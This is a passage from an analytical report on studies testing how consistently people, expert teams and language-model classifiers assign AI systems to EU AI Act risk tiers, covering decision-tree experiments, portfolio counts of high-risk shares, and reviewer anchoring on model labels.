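Of the 16 participants, seven had a legal background. All worked in AI-related fields, 13 of them in academia. Each person first classified four AI systems using only the relevant parts of the draft Act, then four other systems with a decision tree. The tree has 20 yes-or-no questions, and its longest path uses 12. Participants had to choose one of four tiers: prohibited, high, limited or minimal risk. The researchers rotated the cases so that eight people classified each system without the tree and the other eight with it.

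Four of the cases were "obvious", meaning the draft Act mentions them. The other four came from publications that describe them as difficult. Hanif and colleagues scored accuracy only on the obvious cases, because only those had a reference label they could treat as settled. The results by tier, from Hanif's thesis, are as follows.

| Obvious case | Reference tier | Right without the tree | Right with the tree |
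| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam filter | Minimal | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Chatbot | Limited | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Recognising patients' emotions | High | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Remote biometric identification of protesters | Prohibited | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| **All four** | | **21 of 32 (65.6%)** | **23 of 32 (71.9%)** |

Participants gave two more right answers out of 32 with the decision tree, which is weak evidence that it helps. Even if every answer were independent, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 16 percentage points to a gain of 29. Hanif and colleagues point out that the legal group improved more in percentage terms, but each group gained only one right answer. The legal participants went from 10 to 11 out of 14, and the others went from 11 to 12 out of 18.

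All of the improvement came from the spam filter and the chatbot. On the two systems with the strictest rules, participants did slightly worse with the tree. Only three of eight put the emotion-recognition software in the high-risk tier, and most of the others chose limited risk. Among participants without a legal background, correct answers on this case fell from three out of four to one out of five. With so few answers, the drop could be due to chance. But choosing limited risk under-classifies the software, and the combined accuracy figure does not show this error.

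Making people choose a single tier may have added to the errors. Hanif acknowledges that emotion recognition carries transparency duties even when it is high-risk, so participants who chose "limited" were right about those duties but missed the heavier ones that come with the high-risk tier.

Hanif and colleagues also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Cases | Legal | Non-legal | All |
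| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious, without the tree | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Obvious, with the tree | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Difficult, without the tree | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Difficult, with the tree | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.09 |

All of these values are well below 0.67, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The tree seems to have helped non-legal participants agree on the obvious cases, but agreement on the difficult ones, where people would most want help, fell in both groups. Each alpha rests on only four cases, so the small changes in the legal group mean little. But the interviews offer a good explanation for the lower agreement on the difficult cases.

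### How the first question split the participants

People can disagree even when they follow the Delft tree's fixed sequence of questions, beginning with the first question: "Does it potentially cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values?"

A participant who answers "no" to the first question skips every question about prohibited and high-risk uses and goes to question 19, on whether the system is meant to interact with people. A "yes" classifies the system as limited risk. A "no" leads to question 20, about synthetic images, audio and video, and then to a classification of limited or minimal risk.

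Someone classifying the software that recognises patients' emotions may assume that a hospital would use it to help them, answer "no" to significant harm, and reach limited risk after two questions. Reaching the high-risk tier through the tree's question on emotion recognition takes ten answers, and the first must be "yes" to significant harm. Nearly half of the participants thought that a system designed to help patients would not significantly breach anyone's rights, and they ended at limited risk.

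The final Act has no such opening test. Under Annex III, the provider considers how significant the risk is only after finding the use on the list. With the Delft tree, users must make an overall judgement before reading the descriptions that would inform it. People can also weigh harm to "Union values" very differently. One legal participant asked, "significant harm to fundamental rights, what does that mean?" The same participant answered "yes" for the spam filter because it might pose a risk to data protection, and then had to go through the later questions to reach minimal risk.

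More questions also give people more chances to disagree. Two people who agree on each question 95 per cent of the time will follow the same path through ten questions only about 60 per cent of the time. They may agree on the tier more often, because different paths often end at the same tier. In the Delft tree, though, a different answer to the first question can lead one person to "prohibited" and the other to "limited".

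Hanif and colleagues suspect that the legal participants already had an intuition about the right tier and that the questions led them to disagree. This is plausible, because someone who judges a case as a whole can weigh its benefits against its dangers and settle on "high-risk". With the tree, the same person has to decide about harm first, and the rest of the classification follows from that answer.

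None of this counts against decision trees in general. The tree that Schnitzer and colleagues built from the final Act never requires users to make a general judgment about harm. Its users may well agree with each other more often, but its designers didn't measure this.

### Disagreement on the difficult cases

The tree worsened answers most for a social robot that records the behaviour of children with autism to assist their treatment. Without the tree, most participants called the robot high-risk, reasoning that it involved vulnerable children but was there to help them. With the tree, most answers moved to prohibited or limited risk. Participants who saw significant harm were then asked about exploiting vulnerable groups, and some chose "prohibited" because children with autism are a vulnerable group. Participants who saw no significant harm went straight to limited risk. The Act bans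 exploiting people's vulnerabilities, not treating vulnerable people, and a sentence explaining this might have kept many of the answers at high-risk.

Another case was a system that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to push the driver to drive longer. Some participants thought it should be prohibited because it violates human dignity and distorts behaviour. Others saw a benefit to drivers and employers and placed it among the high-risk uses at work. The legal participants who used the tree agreed that the system would cause significant harm, but not that it distorts behaviour. Some of this disagreement probably arose because participants had to guess from the description whether the sound keeps a tired driver awake until the next rest stop or makes the driver work past a safe limit.

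Participants disagreed about whether software that estimates whether an offender will reoffend was prohibited or high-risk, and the decision tree made little difference. Some legal participants counted repeat offenders among the vulnerable groups that the Act protects. Others replied that the law treats tools for supporting law enforcement as high-risk. One participant said that the answer depended on whether the software used biometric data. Under the final Act, it depends instead on whether the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The one-sentence description of the software doesn't mention biometric data or what the prediction is based on.

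The last difficult case was automatic transcription of speech. Most participants agreed that it does little harm, but they disagreed about whether it "interacts" with people, which would make it limited rather than minimal risk. One non-legal participant called it prohibited because they believed that all AI poses significant risks. This was the only difficult case where the decision tree brought the legal participants closer to agreement. They settled on limited risk, but the reference label that Hanif and colleagues took from the literature is "high or minimal".

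The same question about interaction had worked well for the chatbot, where correct answers rose from four to seven. People agree about whether a chatbot interacts with them. A question can therefore work well in a test that includes only systems that clearly fit its wording, and still fail on other products.

### Speed and satisfaction

On average, participants took 103 seconds per case with the tree and 96 seconds without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But all eight participants who knew the draft Act were slower with the tree, and their average rose from about 74 to 132 seconds per case. Seven of the eight who didn't know it were faster, and that group's average fell from about 117 to 75 seconds. One legal participant spent 26 minutes on four cases with the tree. Without her, the overall average would have been lower with the tree than without it.

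Some of the time saved may come from the shortcut after the first question, since a person who answers "no" has at most two questions left. Practice may also explain some of it, because everyone used the tree second, after working through four other cases. Hanif and colleagues acknowledge that order and learning could have affected the results.

All sixteen participants said in the interviews that the tree was helpful. They liked that it was shorter than the law and set out the reasoning in steps. But they agreed less on the difficult cases when they used it, so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to a tool's reliability. One participant from industry would still have consulted a legal team, because the tree failed on some edge cases. Hanif and colleagues also noticed that several participants with a background in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited, whether or not the text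 supported it.

### Practitioners classifying their own systems

Schnitzer and colleagues had 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff each apply the web-based tool to an AI system from their own work, so participants already knew the systems they were classifying. In the first phase, 11 people shared their screens while at least two researchers watched and took notes. The systems they classified included a robot routine for dismantling car batteries, software that detects fights on trains from video, and a chatbot for questions about cybersecurity. In the second phase, 67 people used an improved version alone, while the software logged their clicks and the time they took.

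Several participants misread a question and arrived at the wrong tier, though the researchers don't say how many. Several read the question on prohibited practices too broadly, considering how somebody might misuse the system instead of what it is intended to do. By that reasoning, the fight-detection software could seem prohibited because an operator might someday use the cameras to identify passengers. Schnitzer and colleagues blame the wording of Article 5, which describes actions and their consequences more than a system's properties.

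Since the 2026 amendment, it is sometimes correct to consider more than a system's intended purpose. A questionnaire now has to ask about intended purpose for most prohibited practices and about foreseeable output for the new ban on intimate images and child abuse material, which makes it harder to word.

Participants also found it easier to answer when their system had a clear purpose. Those whose systems had many functions, or were still in development, often couldn't say exactly what they were classifying. Knowing a product well doesn't help if the company hasn't decided what the product is for.

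After the observed sessions, the researchers sent the eleven participants a list of statements, and ten replied. Half of those who answered the relevant item felt confident using the tool on their own. A quarter agreed that the wording of the questions had been difficult for them, but this figure is probably too low because the researchers had sometimes explained questions on request.

In the second phase, when participants had nobody to ask, 21 of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about product-safety law, which combines several legal judgements: which of about twenty EU laws covers the product, whether the AI system is a safety component, and whether the product needs an outside check.

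Participants looked most often at definitions and at examples of classified systems. Only six people (about 9 per cent) clicked to see an expert's contact details, yet in the questionnaire participants rated the availability of an expert highest. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that people value an expert highly when they need one and otherwise don't care. But some participants may have needed an expert without knowing it. For example, an engineer who applies the machinery-law meaning of "safety component" has no reason to feel unsure, and so would not report difficulty or low confidence.

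The 46 participants who reported no difficulty therefore can't be counted as correct. The study measured confidence and use of help, but had no reference labels for scoring the tiers. It also couldn't measure agreement, because no two people independently classified the same system. It is good evidence of which questions confuse practitioners, but not of how often the tool gives the right tier.

### Larger tests with simpler questions

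Two older tests had many more participants, but the participants described AI systems by level or category instead of assigning them a legal tier. These tests are relevant because forms that assign tiers often include similar questions, such as how much harm a system could do or how independently it acts.

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports a survey experiment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In two rounds in late 2020, 361 online workers in the United States made 1,831 classifications of systems such as a missile defence system, a credit scorer and an iceberg detector. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to four different forms. Three covered only the system's impact and autonomy. The fourth was an early version of a framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy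 countries. It had nine questions, including some on data and how the system learns.

Averaged over all the forms, participants' answers matched the experts' 51 per cent of the time. The best short form reached 60 per cent, with 73 per cent for impact and 48 per cent for autonomy. Both questions on that form had three possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 33 per cent. A summary table of the levels helped. People who used one of the short forms without it averaged only 43 per cent.

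Aiken also attributes the best short form's performance to its descriptive labels. That form described autonomy as "perception", "decision" or "action", according to what the system does without a human, while the others used words such as "high" and "low" or "significant" and "minimal". The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because one of the forms with vague labels had similar average accuracy. Even with the descriptive labels, participants answered consistently and accurately on autonomy for only two of eight systems.

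With the nine-question form, users classified 51 per cent of the items consistently, compared with 44 per cent with the best short form. An item counted as consistent if at least 65 per cent of users chose the same level, which is a lenient standard. If exactly 65 per cent chose one of three levels, two users picked at random would agree only 48 to 55 per cent of the time, depending on how the rest divided between the other two levels.

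Users sometimes agreed with each other but not with the experts. For a program that predicts harmful interactions between drugs, 76 per cent of users chose medium autonomy, but the experts had chosen low. Aiken treats accuracy as a weaker measure than consistency because the experts had disagreed among themselves and sometimes lacked information about a system.

Other errors seem to come from what people had heard about a technology. One system only scored the quality of face photographs so that developers could judge how reliable an image was, but 64 per cent of respondents said that it posed a risk to fundamental human rights. Aiken suggests that news about facial recognition may have influenced them. The Delft tree's opening question about harm would be much more open to this influence than a question about whether the system identifies people.

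People who said they were more familiar with AI were no more accurate than others. Eleven US government officials scored 58 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for online workers on the same kinds of form, but eleven people are too few to establish a difference.

Notes published by the OECD (2021) describe an early batch of 114 classifications by 38 online workers, apparently from the same survey, so they shouldn't count as another experiment. The notes also report that, of the people who read a form's instructions but completed no classifications, 76 per cent had been given the long OECD version. The workers who finished the long form were therefore probably more patient or more interested than average, and its results may look better than they would if everyone had to complete it.

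According to the notes, any questionnaire on AI systems also has to establish where a system begins and ends. Users had trouble even with the apparently simple question of a system's sector. A recruitment tool at a retail company could be classed under retail, because of the company, or under administrative services, because of the task.

The OECD (2022) then tested a longer version through a public consultation in June 2021, with respondents from government, business, civil society and universities. It received more than 850 surveys, but only 151 contained a complete classification of one of the seven example systems. For each question, the OECD calculated the share of respondents who gave the most common answer and averaged this share over the systems.

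| Question | Possible answers | Share giving the most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the data identify a person? | 2 | 85% |
| Can users opt out? | 2 | 78% |
| Does the system put human rights at risk? | 3 | 70% |
| How much are humans involved? | 3 | 58% |
| How autonomous is the system? | 3 | 56% |
| Are the data appropriate and of good quality? | 3 | 52% |

Respondents agreed more about a system's effects and economic setting than about its technical features, which matches Aiken's results. They also agreed more about specific applications, such as credit scoring, than about general ones, such as a voice assistant. The OECD later reworded several questions. If answers to a question had varied a lot, the OECD assumed that respondents needed in-depth knowledge of the particular application to answer it, and marked it as one to answer only if objective information is available.

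These percentages are not corrected for chance, and some are based on very few respondents, such as the seven who classified the iceberg detector. On a question with two possible answers, the OECD labelled consistency "medium" if more than 66 per cent of respondents agreed and "high" if more than 75 per cent did. If seven people answered by flipping coins, their answers would receive one of those labels about 45 per cent of the time. The comparison between kinds of question is more trustworthy than any single percentage because it uses data from all seven systems and is consistent with a separate experiment.

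### What a more informative experiment would need

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement as large as the Delft experiment's, from 65.6 to 71.9 per cent, a study would need about 860 independent answers with the tree and as many without. The Delft participants each gave two scored answers per condition on average, so at that rate the study would need about 430 people. Testing a tool that raised accuracy by 20 points would take only around 70 answers per condition, but that is still more than twice what the Delft team had. Half of the participants should also use the tool first, so that gains from practice aren't mistaken for an effect of the tool.

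The descriptions of the systems need as much care as the number of participants. When two people read a one-sentence description of a fatigue alarm and choose different tiers, they may disagree about the law or may have imagined different alarms. The Delft participants asked for the system's purpose, data, output and the setting in which people would use it. An experimenter could give these facts to half of the participants, or ask everyone to write down their assumptions. If full descriptions sharply increased agreement, the remedy would be better documentation; otherwise, someone would have to clarify the legal terms.

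Schnitzer and colleagues' approach avoids invented cases, and it could be extended with little extra work. To measure agreement, a second person from the same team could use the tool on the same product without seeing the first person's answers. Lawyers who had read the product's documentation could then supply reference labels to measure accuracy.

The Delft participants and the online workers also had no reason to prefer one tier over another. Schnitzer and colleagues' participants might have had such a reason, since a low tier would mean less work for their own projects, but the study had no reference labels, so nobody could detect a bias in their answers. An experimenter could test for such bias by paying half of the assessors a bonus for every system that ends up in a low tier and comparing their answers with those of the other half.

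## What experts found when they sorted real portfolios of systems

The Delft participants had to choose a tier for every case, even when they were unsure. In two studies finished by April 2023, lawyers and computer scientists in Germany sorted several hundred real AI systems and could answer that they did not know. Their doubts are better evidence about the rules than a volunteer's would be, because they had training, time and colleagues to ask.

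### 106 company systems, 42 of them unclear

The appliedAI Initiative, a Munich organisation that promotes AI in industry, classified 106 systems while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act (Liebl and Klein, 2023, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*). The systems came from a public library of company uses of AI and covered ten business functions, such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. For each one, the team asked whether it was an AI system, whether the Act applied to it, whether it was prohibited and whether it was high-risk. The team based its labels on the Commission's draft of April 2021 and noted where later drafts would change them.

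The team rated 19 systems (18 per cent) high-risk, 44 (42 per cent) low-risk and one, an airport's face-recognition system, possibly prohibited. It could not classify the other 42 (40 per cent). The high-risk share could be anywhere from 18 per cent, if all the unclear systems were low-risk, to 58 per cent, if all were high-risk. Four areas of the draft account for 35 of the 42 unclear systems.

| Area | Unclear systems | What the team could not settle | Example |
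| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law enforcement | 13 | Whether a company acts "on behalf of" an authority when the law obliges it to look for offences; what counts as an offence or as evidence | Software that checks employees' expense claims |
| Product safety | 12 | Whether AI outside a product can be its safety component; whether a backup system changes the answer | Cameras that inspect passing freight trains for damage |
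| Critical infrastructure | 5 | Whether European or national definitions and size thresholds apply; which parts are safety components | Hazard predictions for a gas supplier's trucks |
| Employment | 5 | What counts as allocating a "task", and in which working relationships | Software that matches callers with call-centre staff |

Some of these doubts come from missing facts, and Liebl and Klein acknowledge that fuller descriptions might have reduced their number. Others arise because one product can have different kinds of customers. For example, the classification of a scanner that finds weaknesses in computer networks was unclear because some buyers might run critical infrastructure and others might not.

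The team also readily labelled systems as unclear. It did so for a recipe chatbot from the food brand Maggi, because telling someone how to peel a pineapple might count as allocating a task based on personal traits. A lawyer would probably have settled that case quickly, since the draft mentions task allocation under employment and home cooks are not Maggi's employees. Liebl and Klein conclude later in the study that private use of such a chatbot is probably not high-risk. They wanted negotiators to write clearer rules, which gave them a reason to report doubts rather than resolve them.

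Two of the labels are hard to reconcile. The team gave a high-risk label to software that flags suspicious bank transactions, because the software assesses whether somebody has committed a crime such as money laundering. It gave an "unclear" label to a similar fraud detector, because a financial institution legally required to look for money laundering may or may not be acting on behalf of the police, but that question applies equally to the first system.

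Liebl and Klein expected companies to choose the high-risk tier when in doubt. But in discussions with EU institutions, they heard that most of the unclear systems could belong in the lower tier. Lawmakers and companies might therefore have put the same systems in different tiers. The study gives only one label per system, so it does not show how often the team's own members disagreed.

### Three raters and 535 German projects

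Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) measured disagreement among reviewers in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*. They started with 760 descriptions of AI projects from an online map of AI in Germany, to which any company or person could add an entry. They removed 151 entries that were empty, too vague, duplicated or not about an AI product. Two doctoral students in computer science and a postdoctoral legal scholar then independently classified the rest under the Act's April 2021 draft, 50 a week. They could answer "not sure", and if a system fitted several tiers, they chose the strictest.

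After each batch, the three met to compare answers. They discarded another 74 entries, 70 of them because the discussion showed that the descriptions had too little detail to classify the systems. Of the remaining 535 systems, they agreed on a tier for 514: 160 high-risk (31 per cent), 39 with transparency duties only (8 per cent) and 315 low-risk (61 per cent). They found no prohibited systems, which isn't surprising because people had chosen to publicise these projects.

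Before discussion, all three had chosen the same tier for 311 of the 514 systems, or 60.5 per cent. Hauer and colleagues calculate that random answers would have produced 26 per cent. Agreement between pairs ranged from 68 to 74 per cent. At least one person was unsure about 139 systems. All three named a tier for the other 375 and agreed on about 83 per cent of them. They disagreed on the remaining 64, so uncertainty was more common than disagreement.

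Hauer and colleagues consider this agreement very high, given that nobody had written the descriptions with the Act in mind, but it is low by the usual standard of 0.67 for Krippendorff's alpha. Pairs agreed on 72 per cent of the systems on average, and chance alone would produce 39 to 48 per cent, depending on whether "not sure" counts as a category. Correcting for chance gives an alpha of roughly 0.5. The published rate also leaves out the 70 thin descriptions and the 21 systems that the three never agreed on. If they had initially differed on all 91, they would have been unanimous on only 51 per cent.

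Most disagreements ended quickly once the three raters talked. Often the computer scientists had misread a legal provision, or the legal scholar had misunderstood the technology. All three were unsure about the same system only three times. These results are a good argument for classifying in mixed teams. Practice helped much less than discussion. Neither the agreement rate nor the number of "not sure" answers changed significantly as the raters gained experience.

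The raters could not agree on how to classify the last 21 systems, even after long discussions. Eight classifications depended on the meaning of "safety component", six on whether a system "interacts" with people, and four on whether a fault could threaten the power supply. One of the eight systems was a hearing aid that uses AI to reduce noise, and the raters could not separate a safety function from the device's main function. Another of the 21 searches chats for adults who try to obtain photos from children or arrange to meet them. It would probably be high-risk if a judicial authority used it, but the description did not specify a user.

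### A database with labels from the drafts

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) combines the two collections into an open list of 641 systems. The appliedAI team classified its 106 systems before March 2023, and the researchers at Kaiserslautern classified their 535 before April 2023. Just under three in ten systems are classified as high-risk, and about one in ten has an unclear classification. Based on the two original studies, appliedAI's collection contains a sixth of the systems but two thirds of the unclear ones.

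The labels predate the Article 6(3) exemption, which lawmakers settled in later negotiations. The exemption would have a limited effect on the totals because it applies only to Annex III uses, and the two studies' counts imply that 135 of the 179 high-risk labels depend on product-safety law instead. It could change at most the other 44, and it does not cover systems that profile people, such as one in the database that builds personality profiles from job applicants' videos.

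The law also changed for identity checks. Liebl and Klein rated a financial firm's voice check on callers as high-risk biometric identification, but the final Act excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that people are who they claim to be. The institute's current *Risk classification database* page still shows two authentication systems as high-risk. The institute offers the list as a reference for anyone classifying a system but warns that the labels, which are based on a reading of a 2021 draft, are old.

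### Why the high-risk share varies

In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk, reasoning that the high-risk rules would apply only in exceptional circumstances. The estimate was not based on a count of applications, and lawmakers had not yet decided which uses to list. The Commission used the range to lower its estimate of compliance costs from about €3 billion, if every application had to comply, to between €100 million and €500 million.

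The later counts are all higher. One is 25.4 per cent, from *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's 2026 study of German startups.

| Source | Unit | Rules | High-risk share | Doubtful cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission, 2021 | All AI applications | Planned rules | 5–15% (assumed) | Not considered |
| Liebl and Klein | 106 company systems | April 2021 draft | 18% | 42 systems, kept in the total |
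| Hauer and colleagues | 514 German projects | April 2021 draft | 31% | 21 unresolved systems, left out |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe | 559 startups, each by its riskiest product | Final Act without Article 6(3) | 25.4% | 69 startups, left out |

The choice of sample alone can explain much of the spread. Medical devices make up 98 of the 160 high-risk systems that Hauer and colleagues found. Without them, the high-risk share falls from 31 to 15 per cent, the top of the Commission's range. Liebl and Klein's library has about ten systems for each business function, so human resources counts nearly as much as marketing, regardless of how many systems companies use in each. Nine of the ten human-resources systems were high-risk. Without that function, the high-risk share falls from 18 to 10 per cent.

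Counting firms instead of products raises the high-risk share. If every startup sells four products, and 7 per cent of all products are high-risk and spread at random among the firms, about 25 per cent of the startups will have at least one high-risk product. The startup figure could therefore fit the Commission's range for applications. If high-risk products cluster in a few specialised firms, the two shares would be closer.

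The same system can fall into a different risk tier depending on which version of the law is applied. Liebl and Klein rated a cyberattack detector at an energy organisation high-risk under the 2021 draft, as a safety component of critical infrastructure. They noted that it would not be high-risk under the Council's draft of November 2022, which said that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. Lawmakers kept that sentence in the final Act. They also added uses to Annex III after 2021, such as pricing life and health insurance, which can raise the share of systems rated high-risk.

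The treatment of doubtful cases affects Liebl and Klein's figure most. It would have been 30 per cent instead of 18 if they had left unclear systems out of the total, as the other two studies did. Hauer and colleagues' figure would rise only to 34 per cent even if all 21 of their unresolved systems were high-risk. Liebl and Klein called 40 per cent of systems unclear, while Hauer and colleagues left only 4 per cent unresolved. This difference is weak evidence of which team applied the law better, because Hauer and colleagues had already discarded many entries whose descriptions were too poor, while Liebl and Klein kept some thinly described systems and called them unclear.

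None of these counts refutes the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 per cent, because nobody has a list of all AI applications in the EU from which to draw a random sample. But they show that the estimate is a poor guide for a company in medicine or recruitment.

### Sorting the same systems blind

The spread from 18 to 31 per cent doesn't show that the raters were unreliable, because one perfectly consistent lawyer could have produced both figures by classifying both collections. Matching figures wouldn't show reliability either. Two teams could each rate 30 of the same 100 systems high-risk but choose entirely different ones, and so disagree on 60 systems.

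A proper test would give several teams the same systems and documentation, without showing them each other's answers or any suggested tier. The three Kaiserslautern raters came closest, but they were individuals rather than teams, and they applied draft rules to short descriptions of the systems.

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) reports a smaller comparison, in which five experts assessed two open-source systems. All five put a hiring tool in the high-risk tier. For a segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. Two of the five, including one who had chosen high-risk, said the documentation did not support the rule on biometric categorisation that decided the tier. The experts were reviewing the output of software that had rated both systems high-risk, so its ratings may have influenced theirs. Two systems are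 also too few to estimate a rate of agreement. No larger blind comparison under the Act as adopted appears to exist.

The teams should come from different organisations, and each should include a lawyer and an engineer. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems by type and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, a chance-corrected measure similar to alpha. The paper cautions that agreement among people with the same professional background shows that they are consistent but not that their interpretation is valid. Five teams from one law firm could share a mistake that a regulator or an engineer would notice.

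At the pace of the Kaiserslautern raters, a team could classify 100 systems for such a test in two weeks. Hauer and colleagues submitted their descriptions and individual ratings for publication with the paper, so a second team could sort the same entries under the same draft law without looking at the first team's answers. Any difference would then come from the raters rather than the sample or the law.

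## Tests of automated classifiers

A language model can sort several hundred AI systems in a day or less, while experts need weeks to do it by hand. To check the model's answers, researchers still need labels to compare them with, and these labels are the weakest part of most published tests.

### Five models vote on German startups

The largest test under the Act as adopted is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's study of 628 German AI startups. An OpenAI model with web search read each startup's website and described its products, 2,451 in all. Each description covered eight points, including the product's purpose, users, data and effect on individuals. Five language models then each gave every product one of seven labels, with reasons, using the description and a long prompt in which lawyers and AI specialists had restated the Act's rules. The final label was the one with the most votes.

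Two reviewers then checked the results independently. If either disagreed with a label, they discussed it and chose the "most reasonable" one. Each startup received the tier of its riskiest product. The reviewers could not classify 69 startups, and the other 559 received these tiers.

| Reviewers' tier | Models: high-risk | Models: transparency duties | Models: low-risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
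| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 | 147 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 | 270 |
| **Total** | **197** | **142** | **220** | **559** |

The models and the reviewers agreed on 501 startups, an accuracy of 89.6 per cent. The models flagged as high-risk every startup that the reviewers put in that tier, so high-risk recall was 100 per cent. Precision was only 72 per cent, because the reviewers confirmed 142 of the 197 startups flagged. Of the 55 false alarms, 49 were startups with no tier-specific duties. Without the reviewers, the study would have reported a high-risk share of 35 per cent instead of 25.

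A firm that believes a tool that has wrongly labelled its product high-risk could spend a lot on unnecessary compliance. The institute cites a study for the European Commission, which estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to bring one high-risk product into compliance.

The models may have been better at judging single products than the table suggests. The startups had about four products each. If the models wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless products at random, about 19 per cent of harmless four-product firms would have at least one false alarm, which is close to the actual share of 18 per cent. Counting by firm can also hide misses, because a firm still counts as a correct "high-risk" if the models flagged its harmless product and overlooked its high-risk one.

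#### How the votes could go wrong

When two labels tied, the software chose the lower tier. If two models labelled a product "high-risk under Annex III", two labelled it "low-risk" and one labelled it "uncertain", the software classified it as low-risk. The institute describes this rule as conservative, but for a regulator worried about missing high-risk systems, the conservative choice would be the higher tier.

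The choice of labels could have the same effect. High-risk products had three separate labels, for Annex I, Annex III and high-risk systems that also have transparency duties. If three models each picked a different one of these and two picked "low-risk", "low-risk" won, even though most of the models had classified the product as high-risk. The institute doesn't report how often this happened. It could have avoided the problem by having the models vote first on whether a product was high-risk and then on the reason.

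Voting also removes only the mistakes that models make independently. If each of five models is wrong about a fifth of all products, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong about only 6 per cent of them. But all five models read the same description, so if the web-search model had left out a deciding fact, all five could get the tier wrong.

#### The startups that nobody could classify

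If the 69 unclassified startups are included in the total, the models gave an accepted tier to 501 of 628 firms, or 80 per cent. It would be unfair to count those 69 as errors, since the reviewers had no right answer for them either. But the 80 per cent figure is a better guide to how often a company using such a tool will get a usable answer.

The institute gives three examples.

| Product | What the website left open |
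| --- | --- |
| Software that predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries | Whether it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure or in a product under the Annex I laws |
| An agent that scans world news | Whether it writes text of its own, which would bring transparency duties, or only finds articles |
| Motion tracking from ordinary video, for sports clubs and medical clinics | Whether it can identify the people it films |

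A stronger model reading the same websites would not do much better, because the websites don't include the facts needed to classify the startups' systems. The startups know those facts. The battery company, for example, can say whether anyone relies on its software to prevent a fire, so a tool that asked each company a question or two could probably settle many of these cases.

The institute mentions other products whose tier depends on a similar detail. Shift-planning software may be low-risk if it uses predicted customer numbers and high-risk if it uses individual employees' characteristics. Maintenance software may be low-risk in a factory and high-risk when it monitors wind turbines.

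#### What the accuracy figure leaves out

The institute did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, because the Commission had not yet published guidance on it. The models and the reviewers therefore applied the same simplified law, and their agreement does not show whether the models can apply the exemption correctly. If 10 of the 142 high-risk startups qualified for it, precision would fall from 72 to 67 per cent.

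The institute also revised the prompt when early checks showed that the models kept misjudging a certain type of product. It doesn't mention setting aside any startups for a final test, and a prompt adjusted to fit these startups may do worse on others. It is also unclear how much the reviewers checked, because the institute writes in one place that they reviewed every classification and in another that they reviewed "600-plus" use cases, which would be about one per startup.

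The five voting models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The study is good evidence of how software performs when its only source is a company's website, but not of how well current models apply the Act.

### Reviewers who see the machine's answer

The institute's reviewers saw the models' label before they judged a product. People who see a suggested answer may accept one they would not have chosen unaided. This weakens the recall figure in particular. A recall of 100 per cent means that the reviewers never moved a startup from a lower tier up to high-risk. The models may have missed nothing, or the reviewers may have seen little reason to look further when a dull description was labelled "low-risk". The institute says it did not use stronger checks because it wanted an exploratory map and not a certification.

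Two studies from 2024 indicate how much a visible label can matter. Both tested GPT-4, so their accuracy scores are out of date, but their evidence on how reviewers behave is still useful.

Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024), in *ExploreGen*, used GPT-4 to generate 138 uses of facial recognition and analysis and assign each to a risk tier. Compliance experts then saw each use with GPT-4's label and reasoning, and could accept the label or choose another. A majority of the experts agreed with GPT-4 on 94.5 per cent of the uses, but agreement among the experts was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.49).

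Both figures can be true at once. If three experts each independently accept the displayed label 85 per cent of the time, the majority will accept it 94 per cent of the time. Any two of them will agree on only about three quarters of the uses, and since most uses fell in just two tiers, much of that agreement would arise by chance. Majority voting can therefore give the classifier a nearly perfect score even when reviewers are fairly divided. Herdel and colleagues suspect that participants may have defaulted to the labels they saw.

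One of the three attention checks in the online survey tested for this by giving a prohibited use a false "low risk" label. But participants had to pass only two of the three, so someone could accept the false label and stay in the study.

The majority could also be wrong. One use was helping police identify suspects in video footage. GPT-4 called it high-risk, reasoning that the Act bans only real-time identification. Two experts wanted it prohibited, and another thought it deserved a lower tier because the police need such evidence. The study counted GPT-4's answer as an error, although it is probably correct.

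Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024), in *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions*, used a similar method for 138 uses of phones and wearable devices. Two of the researchers classified the uses themselves and agreed with GPT-4 on 85 per cent of them. Nine people with legal backgrounds, three for each use, then judged the uses with GPT-4's labels in front of them. The majority verdict matched GPT-4's label for 92.75 per cent of the uses, but all three reviewers agreed on only 48 per cent. Agreement with GPT-4 was about eight points higher among the people reviewing its labels than among those classifying the uses themselves. Seeing the labels may have influenced the reviewers, though the two groups also differed in their training and in how they reached a verdict.

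By the researchers' count, GPT-4 erred by rating high-risk uses as low-risk, the opposite of the startups' pattern. But the researchers' own labels are doubtful. They considered the likely effect on privacy as well as the Act's text, and they rated a wristband that shows parents where their child is as high-risk because children are vulnerable. Annex III of the final Act doesn't list that use. Some of the low-risk ratings they counted as mistakes may therefore have been right.

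### Scenarios written to fit their labels

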